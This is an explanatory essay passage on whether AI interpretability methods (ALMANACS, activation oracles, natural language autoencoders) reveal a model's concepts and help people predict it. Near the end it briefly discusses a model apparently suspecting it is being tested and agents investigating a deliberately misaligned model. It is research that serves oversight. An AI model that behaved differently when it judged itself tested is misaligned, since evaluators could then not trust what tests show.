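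In the comments on Hubinger's post, someone asked Olah where AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that learned without human games, would fall on the curve. He called his answer "wild speculation", but thought the program must have concepts that human players lack. He expected a gradual decline, with concepts that take more and more effort to learn but are very useful to anyone who masters them. The grandmasters' results are consistent with this. He also pointed out that even ordinary image networks use unfamiliar features, such as those that distinguish breeds of dog, so a concept can be new to most people but still learnable.

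Daniel Filan reviewed the post a year later and found the evidence for the whole curve weak. A network's concepts may look human when researchers see a few examples, but a search for the image that most strongly activates a neuron can produce something bizarre. He also argued that clear concepts may still be hard to find, since neuroscientists can't recover people's concepts in detail from a brain's wiring, even though other people understand those concepts easily. Filan knew of no new knowledge about Go that had come from looking inside a program. The later work on AlphaZero partly answers that objection for chess, though it needed the program's search as well as its activations.

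Hubinger suggested that the decline might reflect the limits of an unaided human reader, and that people with AI assistants might be able to keep up. They would then rely heavily on the assistants' explanations being right.

### Do explanations help people predict a model?

One way to test an explanation of a model is to see whether it helps someone predict what the model will do in a new situation. Mills, Su and colleagues (2023) built *ALMANACS*, a set of yes-or-no questions, to test explanations this way. The questions cover topics such as hiring decisions and moral dilemmas and have no objectively correct answers. If the questions had correct answers, as calculus questions do, an explanation of calculus could help someone predict the model's answers without revealing anything about the model.

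GPT-4 was the predictor. It estimated how likely the model was to say yes to a new question after seeing the model's answers to ten similar ones, sometimes with explanations. Many of the new questions contained details missing from the examples. The explanations were of several kinds, including the model's own stated reasons and measures of which words had most influenced its answers.

Mills and colleagues tested whether explanations of two small language models helped GPT-4 predict the models' outputs. They measured GPT-4's errors by KL divergence, where lower is better. Without explanations, the average was 0.10 for one model and 0.08 for the other. With explanations, it ranged from 0.09 to 0.10 for the first and from 0.08 to 0.10 for the second, and no explanation method helped consistently. GPT-4 did predict better when the researchers gave it explanations they knew to be correct, so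 it could use good ones.

Researchers have since trained language models to describe another model's activations in words, which none of those methods did. *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen et al., 2025) introduced one such model, the activation oracle, which takes another model's activations and answers questions about them in ordinary English. It can report information that the input text doesn't state. However, according to *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026), oracles often answer even when their confidence is low, and one evaluation found about half of their free-text answers too generic to check. When an oracle doesn't mention a concept, the concept may still be present in the activations, because, as *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) notes, the oracle may be unable to put it into words.

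*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) trains one copy of a model to turn an activation into a short English description, and a second copy to turn the description back into an activation. Training rewards the first copy when the reconstruction is close to the original. The reconstructions recover 60 to 80 per cent of the variation in the activations.

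When an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 answered an English message in Russian, the descriptions suggested that it took the user for a Russian speaker. This led the researchers to faulty training data that paired translated questions with untranslated answers. They also tested the descriptions by editing them. While Claude was writing a couplet about a carrot, the description mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", changed related words to match, and pushed Claude's activations in the corresponding direction. "Mouse" and "house" became the most common endings, though the change worked only about half the time.

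Šekrst and Geld object that a description can be good enough to reconstruct an activation without being true. Similarly, a library's shelf mark identifies a book without describing its plot. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the descriptions often contain made-up details, although the general theme is usually right. They also acknowledge that reconstruction alone doesn't require readable English. The descriptions are readable because the first copy first learns from summaries that another Claude model wrote, and a penalty then keeps it from drifting too far from their style. Familiar words in a description are therefore poor evidence that the model's concepts are familiar.

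The same problem affects claims about what a model believes. Suspicion of being tested appears in the descriptions more often when Claude is in an artificial test than in a real conversation. Šekrst and Geld reply that a feature that merely detected artificial-looking prompts would follow the same pattern. As with the phone masts, researchers would need to separate the two explanations, for example with a realistic prompt that the model has other reasons to think is a test.

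In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) tested these descriptions on tasks with known answers. They asked Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to judge a blogger's age, the period of a book or the native language of an essay's writer. The model was usually more accurate when it read descriptions of its own activations than when it read the text itself, so the activations contained information that it couldn't report when asked. But longer training sometimes made the descriptions less useful, even as reconstruction kept improving. Scores for identifying a book's period rose early in training and then fell, which is consistent with the idea that a good reconstruction doesn't guarantee a good explanation.

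Bazzani and Mossing also cite a 2026 result by Karvonen and colleagues on a question close to the one behind ALMANACS. Several methods of reading activations, including these descriptions, were no better than the transcript alone for predicting whether changing a prompt would change the model's behaviour. The descriptions have been more useful for helping investigators find hidden problems. AI agents that used them were more successful at discovering why a deliberately misaligned model misbehaved.

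All of these methods describe activations in existing human language. *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models* argues that people will need new words for the concepts models learn in training. Researchers could test such a word much as Schut and colleagues tested AlphaZero's unnamed concepts. They would teach people the word through examples, then check whether those people could predict the model better in new cases.
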